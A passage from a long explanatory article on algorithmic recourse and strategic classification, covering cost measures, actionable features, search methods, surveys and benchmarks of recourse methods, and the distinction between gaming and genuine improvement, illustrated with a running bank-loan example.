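
cost = the largest value, over all features j, of |Qj(new value) − Qj(old value)|

A cost of 0.25 means that the applicant must move at least one feature by 25 percentiles. This makes the measure convenient for audits. In one experiment, Ustun and colleagues trained a credit model on data that excluded everyone under 35, to imitate lenders with few records of young borrowers. The median cost for young adults was 0.66 under this model, compared with 0.14 under a model trained on everyone.

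The other measure is the total log-percentile shift, which Ustun and colleagues use when they compile a list of advice:

cost = the sum, over all features j, of log[(1 − Qj(old value)) / (1 − Qj(new value))]

In the paper, the fraction is inverted, which would make the cost of an increase negative. This measure is meant to make a change count as harder for someone already near the top. A move from the 50th to the 55th percentile of income costs log(0.50/0.45), or about 0.11. A move from the 90th to the 95th costs log(0.10/0.05), or about 0.69, more than six times as much. The survey by Karimi and colleagues gives a similar example for the maximum shift, but both moves cost 0.05 on that measure.

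Percentiles correct one fault of plain distances. In Beretta's example, two people who earn $8,000 and $1,200 a month both need another $700, and a plain distance treats these as the same change. But the maximum percentile shift, like plain distances, rates a change and its reverse as equally hard, although saving money is harder than spending it. Both percentile measures also assume that one percentile is equally hard to gain on every feature, unless an expert supplies different weights.

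### What a person can change

The set A(xF) excludes actions that nobody could take. The survey by Karimi and colleagues sorts features into three classes. A person can act directly on an actionable feature, such as her bank balance. A mutable but non-actionable feature can change only as a result of something else, such as a credit score, which improves when someone keeps paying her debts. An immutable feature, such as birthplace, cannot change.

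The last two classes differ only because features can affect one another. Otherwise, a feature could change only if someone acted on it. The difference matters in the loan example if no other lender will give the applicant a card. Her record is then mutable but non-actionable, and she can act only on her surplus. Raising her surplus also improves her record, so the solution to the causal problem is to raise it by 4/3, at a cost of 4. A search for the nearest profile with her record held at 4 gives an increase of 2, at a cost of 6.

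Some actions are possible only under certain conditions. For example, a patient may be able to have heart surgery only after medicine has brought her blood pressure under control. Programmers can write such conditions into A(xF) as logical rules.

Recourse should also be plausible, meaning that the resulting profile is realistic, which is a separate question from whether the person can act on it. The survey gives the example of a Middle Eastern PhD student who is refused a US visa to attend a conference. Otherwise similar students from other countries get visas, so the same profile with a different birthplace is plausible, but he cannot change where he was born. Conversely, someone may be able to reach a profile that hardly anyone has. The model's training data then contains few similar cases, so its approval may be unreliable.

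The loosest way to enforce plausibility is to keep each feature within its permitted range. Joshi and colleagues are stricter and require the whole profile to be likely. Some methods accept only profiles that belong to a real person or are close to a typical case.

### Finding the answer

For linear models, which add up weighted features as the bank's score does, Ustun and colleagues solve the problem by integer programming, a standard technique for finding the best combination of whole-number or yes/no choices. The program lists the permitted changes to each feature, calculates the cost of each, and represents each change by a variable that is 1 if the person makes it and 0 if not. A solver then selects at most one change per feature so that the score reaches the threshold at the lowest total cost.

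In the loan example, let a1 and a2 be the increases in surplus and record points, in whole units. Leaving aside the effect of one on the other, they have to satisfy

0.5·a1 + 0.5·a2 ≥ 1

The applicant can do this by adding two record points at a cost of 2, two units of surplus at a cost of 6, or one of each at a cost of 4. The solver returns the lowest-cost option. To produce a flipset, it then rules out that combination of features and searches again, which gives the other two options in order of cost. It stops when no options remain. In Ustun and colleagues' experiments, the solver took less than a tenth of a second to find the best action or prove that none existed.

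Causal recourse need not be harder to compute than this. Beretta shows that if the causal equations are linear and actions add to them, the effects of separate actions add up. For the loan, a program can therefore use the same kind of calculation, with a weight of 0.75 on surplus to include the effect of surplus on the record.

In general, however, both problems are NP-hard. A method guaranteed to solve every case quickly would also quickly solve a large family of notoriously difficult problems, and nobody has found such a method. One source of difficulty is the number of profiles, which reaches 10^20 with 20 features that can each take ten values. In a linear model, a program can work out each feature's contribution separately, but in a more complex model the effect of one change can depend on all the others. For example, a model made of many small decision trees could have one tree for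 each condition in a logic puzzle and approve only profiles that satisfy every condition. Finding any accepted profile would then mean solving the puzzle.

Even the linear case is NP-hard when changes come in fixed steps, because finding the easiest set of steps that reaches a threshold is a version of the knapsack problem, a classic NP-hard problem. Solvers can still handle credit models of this type because the models are small. The card-holder data that Ustun and colleagues used had 16 features. According to Beretta, causal recourse is at least as hard as searching for a profile, because the program may also have to consider every combination of features that a person could act on. With 20 features, there are more than a million combinations.

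Most methods therefore either can't guarantee the best answer or need full access to the model. Wachter and colleagues use gradient descent, which adjusts the profile little by little until the model's output reaches the desired value. This is fast but can get stuck at a solution that is better than those nearby but not the best overall, so they run it from several random starting points and keep the best result. Integer programming and related logical methods can guarantee the best answer, but they need full access to the model, which a bank is unlikely to give an outsider. Genetic algorithms, which repeatedly alter and recombine candidate profiles, need only the model's decisions, but they don't guarantee the best answer, or any answer at all.

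### When no action is enough

For some people, no permitted action leads to approval. *Prediction without Preclusion* (Kothari, Kulynych and colleagues, 2023) gives a small example in which the most accurate model leaves people in this position. A lender has records on 150 people, divided into four groups by two yes/no features: whether they have applied before and whether they are at least 60. Both features can change from no to yes but never back. In three of the groups, most people repaid, so the model approves them. The fourth group is the 42 people who are at least 60 and have applied before. Only 15 of them repaid, so the model makes the fewest mistakes by refusing all 42. None of them, including the 15 who repaid, can move to a group that the model approves.

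Ustun and colleagues work out when a linear model can leave people without recourse. If everyone can change all the features the model uses, and the model does not give everybody the same decision, everyone has recourse. If the model uses even one immutable feature and the other features have upper and lower limits, some people may have no recourse, because they cannot change the other features enough to make up for the immutable one.

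Whether people have recourse can depend on routine technical choices. Ustun and colleagues' card-holder models differed only in a setting that encourages a model to use fewer features, but some of them left people without recourse. The stricter settings made the models drop actionable features, and the median cost of recourse for people who still had it rose from 0.20 to 0.39. These settings had little effect on accuracy, so a developer who compared only error rates would have had little reason to notice the loss of recourse.

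Proving that someone has no recourse is difficult because a program can miss recourse that exists. Kothari and colleagues call this error a blindspot. It occurs, for example, when a program considers only profiles that already appear in the data. The opposite error is a loophole, where the program returns an action that breaks the rules. Gradient descent, for instance, changes features by tiny amounts, so it can suggest a fractional number of credit cards. Someone who needs two more years of account history will also be two years older when she has it. A program that overlooks this may recommend an action that puts her in an age group the model treats less favourably.

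Their own method lists everything that a person could become. The reachable set contains each profile that she can get to by a permitted action, including her present one:

R(x) = {x + a : a in A(x)}

To build the set, a solver repeatedly finds the smallest permitted action and excludes it from later searches, until none is left. An auditor then runs the model on each profile in the set. The person has recourse if the model approves at least one profile, and none if it rejects them all. If the set is too large to list and the model rejects every profile checked so far, the result is inconclusive. The method works for any type of model, and an auditor can reuse the same sets to compare several models before a bank selects one. The method guarantees a complete set for features with discrete values.

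It is sometimes useful for a prediction to be one that people cannot change. Kothari and colleagues give the example of content moderation, where a platform does not want people to get harmful posts accepted by changing irrelevant details. But they argue that in lending and hiring, a refusal that applicants cannot change can shut them out of credit or work.

An audit's result also depends on the rules the auditor supplies. Kothari and colleagues recommend using only rules that apply to everybody, such as the rule that age cannot fall. If someone has no recourse under these rules, she has none in practice. But if the audit finds that she has recourse, her own circumstances may still rule it out.

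### Limits that differ from person to person

Budde and colleagues' 2026 paper builds these personal limits into the causal problem. In their version, Budde and colleagues replace the general set of permitted actions with a smaller set for each person u, and the general cost with a personal one:

cost_u(a; x) = the sum, over the features i that u can change, of w_u,i · cost_i

A hard constraint removes a feature from the person's set altogether. A soft constraint leaves it in but gives it a larger weight w_u,i, because she would find it difficult to change. The applicant supplies this information before the program produces any advice, by marking the features she cannot change and ranking or scoring the rest. (Such answers reveal her true costs only roughly, and other researchers try to learn these by asking further questions.)

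Budde and colleagues used artificial loan data with a known causal model to test the effect of hard constraints. Income, savings, loan size and loan duration could in principle be changed, but each simulated applicant could change only a random selection of them. One of their programs used the true causal equations and returned only plausible profiles. It found successful advice for 96% of refused applicants who could change all four features, 80% of those who could change three, 54% for two and 22% for one.

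A faster program, which uses neural networks and treats plausibility as a goal rather than a strict rule, still found a route to approval for 84% of the applicants who could change a single feature. But only 26% of its suggested profiles were at least as common in the data as the applicant's original one. It kept its success rate high by suggesting unusual profiles, which applicants may not be able to reach in practice. The average cost of successful advice hardly rose in either case, so an auditor looking only at cost would miss most of the problem.

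Soft constraints were less damaging. When the simulated applicants ranked the four features by difficulty, the program given the true equations succeeded as often as before. It still recommended changing an applicant's least preferred feature in 39% to 49% of cases, depending on how steeply the weights rose, down from 61%. Such advice is useless to an applicant who ranked the feature last because she cannot change it, so Budde and colleagues conclude that a system has to let people distinguish "difficult" from "impossible".

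Limits on what each person can change can also hide unfairness. In another simulation, Budde and colleagues assigned each applicant a race at random, with no influence on income, savings or any other feature. They then let each applicant change only two of the four features, and made race affect which two were likely to be changeable. The advice became harder to follow and less plausible for some racial groups than for others. An audit that assumed everyone could change all four features would not reveal this gap. The researchers invented these limits to show that the effect is possible. Measuring it among real applicants would require data on what each of them can change, which lenders' records do not normally contain.

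## What do surveys of the research report?

Newcomers to research on recourse usually start with the survey by Karimi and colleagues, the source of the two minimisation problems above. It appeared as a preprint in 2020 and in a journal in 2022. Surveys of neighbouring topics refer readers to it, including one on counterfactual explanations, one on the robustness of those explanations, and one on how people respond to decision models. These three surveys used different methods to select papers, and they sometimes use the same word in different senses.

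### Many profiles, few actions

Karimi and colleagues compare more than 50 technical papers, dated from March 2014 to November 2020, in a table. They do not say in the preprint how they searched for these papers. For each method, they record which types of model it works with, which limits on actions and profiles it can handle, how much access to the model it needs, and whether its code is public. They warn against reading the table as a ranking, because researchers tested the methods in different settings.

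Their main finding is that the "vast majority" of this work produces counterfactual explanations and not recommendations for action. (The published version has "most".)

They also name four assumptions that researchers usually make without stating them: that how the world works is known and stable, that the model is fixed, that only the person seeking recourse changes anything, and that everyone is truthful. The loan example relies on all four. The unrecorded part of the applicant's history stays at 2, the bank keeps its weights and threshold, nobody else's actions matter, and she reports her surplus honestly. The third assumption excludes, for example, political action, through which campaigners might change a law and remove an obstacle that no applicant could remove alone.

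Karimi and colleagues briefly discuss truthfulness on the part of both applicants and institutions. An applicant who has learned something about the model, perhaps from advice given to people like her, may exaggerate some of her attributes. An institution can often choose among many equally good explanations and give the most socially acceptable one, much as in explanation hacking. A regulator could audit either side at random. It could also require institutions to offer several different routes, but each extra explanation reveals more about the model. The discussion leaves open how to judge the unused credit cards, since an applicant who opens them has a better record and reports it truthfully.

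Even one explanation can reveal something about other people. Suppose the bank tells the loan applicant that (4, 6) is her nearest accepted profile, at a distance of 2, and explains how it measures distance. She can work out that the bank would refuse anyone whose profile is less than 2 from hers. A friend with the same surplus and five record points is at a distance of 1, so she knows the bank would refuse the friend too.

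### Explanations that survive small changes

Verma, Dickerson and Hines (2020), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning*, reviewed 39 papers that propose ways of generating counterfactual explanations and checked the algorithms against a common list of properties. Of the 29 algorithms in their main table, 10 consider which features a person can change, and only 3 consider how features affect one another. These findings agree with those of Karimi and colleagues, though the two surveys include many of the same papers.

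Ustun and colleagues distinguished recourse from counterfactual explanations because only recourse takes into account whether a person can make the changes. Verma and colleagues say that this difference "has blurred", because newer counterfactual methods take this into account too. The title of the journal version, *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourses for Machine Learning* (Verma, Boonsanong and colleagues, 2024), includes both terms. But a method may rule out lowering a person's age and still ignore how a higher surplus affects their credit record, so the distinction between a profile and an action remains.

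Verma and colleagues say that a user study could count as the gold standard for testing this kind of advice, but they found none in the papers they collected. Researchers instead measured stand-ins, such as the share of suggested profiles that the model accepts, how far those profiles are from the original, and how many features change.

The most explicit search is by Jiang, Leofante and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Counterfactual Explanations in Machine Learning*. They searched Google Scholar for phrases that combine "robust", "stable" or "consistent" with terms such as "counterfactual explanation" and "recourse". They kept technical papers from 2017 onwards and then looked for others that cite three influential early works. Their table contains 35 methods:

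- 18 aim at advice that still works after a small change to the model, for example because the bank has retrained it on newer data.
- 9 allow for people who do not follow the advice exactly.
- 3 deal with several equally accurate models that may disagree.
- 5 try to ensure that similar people receive similar advice.

The least demanding advice takes a person only just to the threshold, so a small change in the scoring rule or a small shortfall by the applicant can lead to another refusal. If the bank changed its weights from 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.51 for surplus and 0.49 for record points, an applicant who had reached (4, 6) by opening cards would score 4.98 and be refused again. If she had instead tried to raise her surplus by €133 and managed €130, she would score 4.975 under the original weights and also be refused.

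Advice that takes a person further past the threshold is safer but usually requires more effort. Jiang and colleagues say that researchers understand this trade-off less well for neural networks, where some robust methods have found advice that requires less effort than the advice from ordinary methods. Most of the papers compare a new method with no more than two other robust methods, and none includes an experiment with users. The model changes in these papers mostly result from new data or requests to delete old data. Other researchers study changes that the advice itself causes.

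### What "recourse" means to different researchers

A separate group of researchers starts from the decision maker's problem. They study strategic classification, in which people know a model's decision rule and change their features in response. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (Podimata, 2025) introduces this field and sorts its papers by their main concern. Work on robustness assumes that people always game the model and tries to keep it accurate anyway. Work on fairness examines how this affects different groups. Work on improvement and causality allows for changes that make a person better qualified.

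Podimata uses "recourse" almost as a synonym for improvement. From the perspective she calls "improvement" or "recourse", every change that people make in response to a model is a genuine improvement. Formally,

h*(x) < h*(x̂)

where x is the person's profile before the change, x̂ is her profile afterwards, and h* gives the true value of the target. For Ustun and colleagues, by contrast, recourse requires only that the model accept x̂. The loan applicant's options show that neither condition implies the other:

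| Action | Score afterwards | Does the bank approve her? | Would she repay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain two record points with unused cards | 5 | yes | no |
| Raise surplus by €100 | 4.75 | no | yes |
| Raise surplus by €133 | 5 | yes | yes |

The first action is recourse for Ustun and colleagues only, and the second only in Podimata's sense.

This can mislead people who read across the two fields. Under the heading of improvement and recourse, Podimata reports that simple linear rules are enough to encourage a single person to improve. A reader who had Ustun and colleagues' definition in mind might wrongly conclude that linear models always leave people a route to approval. Podimata also gives the usual definition of recourse in a footnote, and in her discussion of fairness she uses the word for the effort needed to reverse a refusal. Readers therefore have to check whether each result concerns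 the model's decision or the target.

Other terms are also used inconsistently. Karimi and colleagues call the nearest accepted profile a contrastive explanation, whereas Verma and colleagues use that term for a statement of which features had to be present, and which absent, for the model to decide as it did. In research on recourse, advice is robust if it keeps working when the model changes, while in research on strategic classification, a model is robust if it stays accurate when people change their features. These aims can conflict. For example, if a bank made its model robust by having it ignore unused cards, advice to open them would stop working. *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) describes "robustness" as an overloaded term even within research on recourse. It also questions whether more robustness is always better, finding that a promise of robust advice widens disparities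 between groups.

Another example is "performative prediction", in which deploying a model changes the data it later receives. Podimata first uses the term as another name for her whole field but later treats it as a separate framework. Researchers on performative prediction make assumptions about how smoothly the data shift, while those on strategic classification model what each person wants and how much each change would burden them.

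### How the methods compare now

Karimi and colleagues ended their survey by calling for a common benchmark, and Amir-Hossein Karimi has since helped to build one. In *Recourse Bench*, Ahmed, Khotanlou and colleagues (2026) tested 27 methods on four types of model and four public datasets, which cover income, reoffending, house prices and credit defaults. This gave about 200 workable combinations. For each, they drew up to 50 refused cases and measured how often the method found a profile that the model accepted, how much the new profile differed from the original, how closely it resembled real profiles, and how long the method took.

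Here are the results of six methods for a neural network trained on the credit data, which have 20 features:

| Method | Success rate | Features changed | Distance from real profiles | Total time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter and colleagues' gradient descent | 70% | 7.9 | 0.21 | 38 |
| ArgEnsemble, for models that disagree | 100% | 6.4 | 0.15 | 1 |
| CoGS, a genetic algorithm | 98% | 1.3 | 0.39 | 2 |
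| DiCE, for varied suggestions | 100% | 7.8 | 0.32 | 349 |
| ROAR, for changes to the model | 100% | 20 | 1.24 | 61 |
| PROBE, for inexact execution | 50% | 9.0 | 0.22 | 764 |

Ahmed and colleagues conclude that no method is best overall. For example, CoGS requires the fewest changes, but its profiles resemble real ones less than ArgEnsemble's. Results depend heavily on the type of model. Gradient descent succeeded in every case with a linear model of the credit data. On the reoffending data, the success rate of a method called LARR fell from 100% with a linear model to 0% with a neural network. Each test used at most 50 cases, so differences of a few percentage points mean little.

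The success rates also need careful interpretation. They measure only whether the model accepts the suggested profile, so advice that nobody could follow can count as a success. For example, ROAR changed all 20 features in the credit data, although the benchmark treats sex and age group as unchangeable. On the reoffending data, it changed all seven features, including race.

In a separate test, Ahmed and colleagues compared seven methods designed to produce robust advice. They trained one neural network on German credit records and another on a second version of those records. All the suggestions from one method, LARR, worked on both networks. For each of the other six methods, between 34% and 76% of suggestions worked on both.

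They also checked whether they could reproduce the original papers' results. For 15 of the 27 methods, 517 of their 725 figures came within 15% of the published ones. Agreement ranged from 32 out of 32 for one method to 1 out of 4 for another. They checked the remaining methods more loosely, in several cases on small artificial examples, because the original code or data were missing or the papers gave no exact figures.

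The benchmark does not yet support structural causal models, though Ahmed and colleagues plan to add them. For now it mainly compares ways of finding a profile, so it cannot show which method finds the easiest action.

### Preferences and deployed systems

The frameworks in these surveys take people's preferences as given. Karimi and colleagues include them in the cost of an action. In Podimata's basic model, a person subtracts the cost of changing her features from the value she places on the result, and neither the cost nor the value changes as she acts. The "feature preference" column in Verma and colleagues' main table records only whether an algorithm takes into account which features a person can change. However, one of the algorithms they describe tries to learn which changes a user would prefer. *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* (2022) presents another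 that asks each person a few questions before making a recommendation.

Better measurement at the start does not help if preferences change later. The applicant whose easiest route was to work extra shifts may get worn down by them. If another €100 of monthly surplus then takes him more than 1.5 units of effort, opening cards becomes easier, but he has still been advised to work.

Evidence from deployed systems is also scarce. *Fairness in Algorithmic Recourse Through the Lens of Substantive Equality of Opportunity* (2024) reports that its authors know of no public dataset of real recourse. Researchers rely on old datasets that were not collected to study recourse, such as German credit records released in 1994. The standard example, a bank that tells a refused applicant how to get a loan, "does not seem to exist outside of literature". The closest real practice the paper identifies is the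 standard reason codes in US adverse-action notices, which give applicants no figure to aim for.

Tests with users are also difficult to arrange. *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* explains that a realistic test needs participants who feel that a machine has treated them unfairly in a decision about their own lives. Researchers have since run some studies with users, but in invented situations.

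Podimata describes a similar gap in her own field. Economists and others have documented many cases of people adapting to rules, including in school exams and health care. But she says the field lacks a concrete application in which researchers could deploy their algorithms and compare them with alternatives. She suggests recommender systems and health insurance as candidates. For recommender systems, researchers would first have to establish whether users deliberately adapt their behaviour to the system, and what they want from it when they do.

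## When is changing one's features gaming, and when is it improvement?

Children from homes with many books tend to do well at school, so a school could use the number of books to predict which applicants will succeed. Parents who found out could fill an attic with books nobody reads. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues use this example in *Strategic Classification* (2015) to introduce the problem that gave the field its name. They define gaming as using methods that are neither dishonest nor against the rules to gain an unintended advantage. Keeping the rule secret is an unreliable defence, because outsiders can often work it out from the decisions.

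### A game with two moves

In this model, the institution moves first by publishing a rule f, which gives 1 for acceptance and −1 for refusal. The applicant then decides whether to change her features from x to some other profile x′, at a cost of c(x, x′). She chooses the profile that maximises

f(x′) − c(x, x′)

Acceptance is worth 2 to her, the difference between 1 and −1. She therefore moves to the accepted profile that costs least to reach if that cost is below 2, and otherwise stays put. The institution tries to choose the rule that makes the most correct decisions after everyone has responded in this way.

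Effort in the loan example is measured on a different scale, so suppose the loan is worth 5 units of effort to the applicant. She can get it by opening cards, which takes 2 units, or by raising her surplus, which takes 4. Either is worth doing, but she opens the cards because that leaves her 3 units better off instead of 1.

This is nearly the same calculation as the causal recourse problem, which also looks for the easiest route to acceptance, except that the applicant can now give up. If she could not open cards and the loan were worth only 3 units to her, a recourse program would still return the route that takes 4, even though she would not take it. Researchers who study recourse give the answer to the applicant to help her respond, while those who study strategic classification work it out for the institution, which can then choose a rule that reduces the effect of her response.

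Suppose the bank wants to lend only to people whose scores were at least 5 before they responded, and that all applicants have the same costs and value the loan at 5 units. A record point takes 1 unit of effort and adds 0.5 to the score, so nobody will raise her score by 2.5 or more. The bank can therefore move its threshold to just under 7.5. The applicant with a score of 4 would need almost seven more record points, so she gives up. Someone who starts at 5 still gets the loan, but her effort is nearly as great as the loan's value to her.

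Hardt and colleagues give an efficient way to find such rules when each profile can be assigned a number and the effort of moving from one profile to another is the difference between their numbers. Without restrictions on how this effort varies, finding even a nearly optimal rule is NP-hard. They also tested their method on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, where it beat a standard classifier even when spammers gamed the system only a little.

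In the model, whether a decision is correct depends on the features people started with. If the applicant raised her surplus to 6 and received the loan, the approval would count as a mistake, even though she would repay. *Causal Strategic Classification* (Horowitz and Rosenfeld, 2023) drops this assumption, so training has to account for changes in people's features and any resulting change in the target.

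The bank and its applicants also share some interests, since both gain when a borrower repays a loan. Levanon and Rosenfeld (2021), in *Strategic Classification Made Practical*, train models by simulating how each person would respond, and they add recourse as a second training goal. They report that users can benefit considerably with little loss of accuracy. They also note that a bank may have some control over how difficult or expensive gaming is. A bank that issues its own credit cards, for example, decides who can have one and what the fees are.

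### The causal test

*Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) distinguishes gaming from improvement using a structural causal model that includes the target. An action that changes the prediction is gaming if it leaves the target unchanged and improvement if it also changes the target for the better. In the loan example, opening unused cards is gaming and raising the surplus from 4 to 5⅓ is improvement.

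Miller and colleagues apply a similar test to whole rules. The improvement that a rule f encourages is

I(f) = average target after people respond to f − average target before

Under this definition, a rule encourages improvement if this average is positive, and gaming otherwise. A rule can therefore pass the test even if many people game it.

Whether an action is gaming or improvement depends on facts that may be hard to establish. Suppose a software company's hiring model favours applicants who contribute to open-source projects. An applicant who starts contributing is improving if contributing makes people better programmers, but gaming if good programmers merely tend to contribute more. The company's records could look the same in both cases.

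A model that relies only on effect variables can lead to either improvement or gaming, so the company cannot tell which to expect just by checking whether its model uses them. Suppose the bank looked only at credit records and lent to anyone with five points. The loan applicant has four. If no other lender will give her a card, she can gain the fifth point only by raising her surplus to 6, and she will then repay, so the rule leads to improvement. If she can get cards, the same rule leads to gaming. Miller and colleagues construct a similar case, in which changing a cause and its effect together is easier than changing the effect alone.

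### Why good incentives need causal knowledge

Miller and colleagues prove that anyone who can reliably design rules that encourage improvement must know, or be able to find out, which variables affect which. Suppose a program takes a dataset and a measure of how hard each variable is to change, and either returns such a rule or reports that none exists. Someone gives it two linked variables, such as surplus and credit record, with the credit record as the target, and specifies that people can change only their surplus. If surplus affects the credit record, the program returns a rule. If the credit record affects surplus instead, changing surplus doesn't change the record, so the program reports that no rule exists. The result therefore shows which variable affects the other, and repeating the test for every linked pair would give the direction of every arrow in the causal graph.

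These directions generally cannot be inferred from records alone, so the program must have had another source of information about them. The proof assumes that wherever one variable affects another, some change to the first improves the second on average.

Miller and colleagues emphasise that an institution can still create good incentives despite this result, because it can run experiments. Podimata describes later work in which the institution publishes a rule, observes how people's features and outcomes change, and uses this to estimate which features affect outcomes. A bank, for example, would lend to people who had followed different kinds of advice and wait to see who repaid.

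Common sense is a poor substitute for such evidence. Miller and colleagues cite a study in which rewarding employees for punctuality did not make them more productive, though one might expect it to.

### When a rule can induce the right effort

An institution that knows what causes what may still be unable to get people to make the effort it wants. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, work out when it can do so. In their example, a teacher sees a student's test and homework marks but not how the student earned them. Suppose an hour of studying adds 2 to both marks, an hour of cheating on the test adds 3 to the test mark only, and an hour of copying homework answers from the internet adds 3 to the homework mark only.

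An hour of cheating or copying adds 3 to one mark, while an hour of study adds 2 to both. To match an hour of study, the student would have to cheat for 40 minutes and copy for another 40. If the teacher gives the two marks equal weight, an hour of study adds 2 to the final grade, and an hour of either alternative adds 1.5. If marks rise in proportion to effort, studying is the best choice whenever the test counts for between one-third and two-thirds of the grade. But if an hour of study added only 1 to each mark, the student could match it with 20 minutes of cheating and 20 of copying, and studying would not be the best choice under any weighting.

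Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that a rule can induce a particular use of effort only if people have no substitute that takes less effort and leaves every feature at least as high. If there is no such substitute, a weighted sum of the features can induce that use of effort, and they give an efficient method for finding the weights. More complicated rules that never penalise someone for having higher features cannot induce anything that a weighted sum can't.

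In the loan example, cards are no substitute for a higher surplus, because no number of cards raises the surplus. Suitable weights must therefore exist. Call them w1 for surplus and w2 for the record. A unit of effort spent on surplus raises it by 1/3 and the record by 1/6, while a unit spent on cards raises the record by 1. Surplus is the better use of effort if

w1/3 + w2/6 > w2, which means w1 > 2.5·w2

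The bank's equal weights fail this condition. If it changed them to 0.8 and 0.2, the applicant would still have a score of 4. To get the loan through cards alone, she would need five more points from them, at a cost of 5. Raising her surplus by 1.11 would also get her the loan, at a cost of 3.33. She would therefore raise her surplus to 5.11, which would make her creditworthy.

The bank can find these weights only if it knows how applicants' efforts affect their features. People also differ in how much effort they need. Someone who needs 6 units to raise her surplus by one would still find the cards easier. Kleinberg and Raghavan also assume that people always try to raise their score as far as they can. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) extends their work to decisions with a threshold, where people need only a good enough chance of passing and may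 not fully understand the rule.

### Hard cases

Test preparation is hard to classify as gaming or improvement. Kleinberg and Raghavan quote a list of seven kinds from the education researcher Daniel Koretz: working more effectively, teaching more, working harder, reallocation, alignment, coaching and cheating. Supporters of high-stakes tests hope for the first three. Whether reallocation, for example, counts as improvement depends on the target. A teacher who moves lesson time from untested topics to tested ones improves students' knowledge of the tested topics. If the target is knowledge of the whole subject, the same change may leave that knowledge no better or make it worse. Employers have this problem too, because suitability for a job is a vague target.

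A test score can rise because a student studied or because she cheated. *Learning under Imitative Strategic Behavior with Unforeseeable Outcomes* (2024) argues that labeling an observed feature as causal or non-causal is therefore sometimes meaningless. Applying the causal test to actions instead avoids this problem, but institutions usually see only the features.

The test also, awkwardly, counts some honest people as gaming when they present themselves better. Suppose a skilled programmer rewrites her CV so that a hiring model rates her skills accurately. Her skills stay the same, so the test counts the rewrite as gaming, even though it leads to the right decision. The creditworthy applicant at (5, 4), whom the bank wrongly refuses, would also be gaming if she opened unused cards to get her loan. In Hardt and colleagues' model, this would be a success for the bank, since the final decision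 is correct. Alhanouti and Naghizadeh (2025), in *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement*, similarly find that a firm's best policy can allow gaming by qualified people who would otherwise be rejected, because the firm benefits from accepting them.

Calling an action gaming in this sense is therefore not an accusation. Under the causal test, both the programmer and someone who invents a degree are gaming, whereas Hardt and colleagues' definition excludes lies. Miller and colleagues add that people usually judge responses as good or bad from the institution's point of view. They cite an argument by Jenna Burrell and colleagues that people can have a legitimate interest in controlling how a rule treats them, whether by gaming or improvement. König and colleagues think gaming may be justified when a model serves a morally questionable purpose.

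Some changes are neither gaming nor improvement. Kleinberg and Raghavan mention an example from the writer Virginia Eubanks, in which a tool predicts risks to children partly from their families' use of public services. Parents may avoid food stamps or public housing for fear of being labeled high risk. This lowers the predicted risk but could leave their children worse off.

### Improvement-focused recourse

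König and colleagues would leave the model alone and change the advice. Their method, improvement-focused recourse, finds the action that solves this problem:

minimise cost(a; x) over all available actions a

subject to γ(a) ≥ γ̄, where γ(a) = P(Y = 1 after the action | do(a), x)

Here x is the person's profile before she acts, and do(a) means that she takes action a. The term γ(a) is the probability that she will then meet the target, and γ̄ is the lowest acceptable probability, such as 0.95. Causal recourse requires the model to accept her, whereas this problem requires her to be likely to repay. Because every action has a cost, the solution includes only changes to causes of the target.

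Avasarala and colleagues consider a version that instead requires the predicted score to rise by a set amount. They describe it as closely related to König and colleagues' method, but the loan applicant could meet this requirement by opening credit cards.

Calculating γ(a) for one person takes a full structural causal model. A program with only the causal graph can calculate an average for people who share that person's values on every feature the action leaves unchanged, provided that no unrecorded factor affects more than one variable. In the hospital example, it could calculate how much vaccination reduces the risk for people in a visitor's postcode. The individual calculation would also take her symptoms into account.

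König and colleagues tested the method on simulated people, including job applicants whose programming skill an employer predicted partly from their profiles on GitHub, a code-sharing site. Counterfactual explanations and causal recourse produced only recommendations to adjust these profiles, for instance by recording more changes to their code. Applicants who did so were accepted, but almost none became qualified. Improvement-focused recourse produced recommendations to get a degree or gain experience, which takes more effort. These tests used correct causal knowledge, which employers and lenders rarely have.

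### Creditworthy but refused

In the loan example, the improvement-focused recommendation is for the applicant to raise her surplus by 1, at a cost of 3. This would make her creditworthy, but her score at (5, 4.5) would be only 4.75, so the bank would still refuse her. Raising her surplus by 4/3, at a cost of 4, would make her creditworthy and get her the loan.

The bank could avoid this problem by recommending only actions that lead to both improvement and acceptance. König and colleagues object that requiring acceptance is redundant if improvement already leads to it. If it doesn't, the requirement rules out an easier way to improve merely because the model's score doesn't reflect it. The applicant would be creditworthy without her fourth unit of effort, which only makes up for an error in the bank's score.

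They would change how the bank decides when she returns. It should estimate

P(Y = 1 after the action | new profile, old profile, do(a))

which uses her original profile and what she did as well as her present features. If the bank accepts everyone whose estimate exceeds a threshold t, her chance of acceptance is at least

(γ(a) − t) / (1 − t)

If t is 0.5, then an action with a 95% chance of making her creditworthy has at least a 90% chance of getting her accepted. If the action has only a 75% chance of making her creditworthy, the minimum chance of acceptance falls to 50%.

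König and colleagues prove that an ordinary model is enough for the version based on similar people, as long as it makes the best possible predictions from its features and was trained on profiles like the new ones. Acting on causes does not change how the features relate to the target, so such a model stays accurate. The bank's score does not predict that well. Under it, the bank refuses everyone at (5, 4.5), although they would all repay.

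If the bank told the applicant that earning another €100 a month would make her creditworthy, it has no good reason to refuse her once she does. She could contest a refusal as a mistake because it would contradict the bank's own advice. If the bank cannot promise acceptance, it should say so before she takes on the extra hours. König and colleagues suggest giving people the probability of acceptance and explaining which group it applies to. If the bank does refuse her, she may still be able to borrow from another lender with a more accurate model.

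The bank's obligation is weaker if it gave no advice, or if it told her only that she would probably become creditworthy. With a 75% chance of repayment, one borrower in four defaults, and the bank may reasonably want better odds. But it should then apply the same standard to its advice, so that people know what they are working towards.

If a bank advises people to open credit cards and promises to accept those who do, König and colleagues point out, it commits itself to wrong decisions. If it makes no promise, people may spend effort on something that neither improves their finances nor gets them a loan.

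### Rules that encourage improvement

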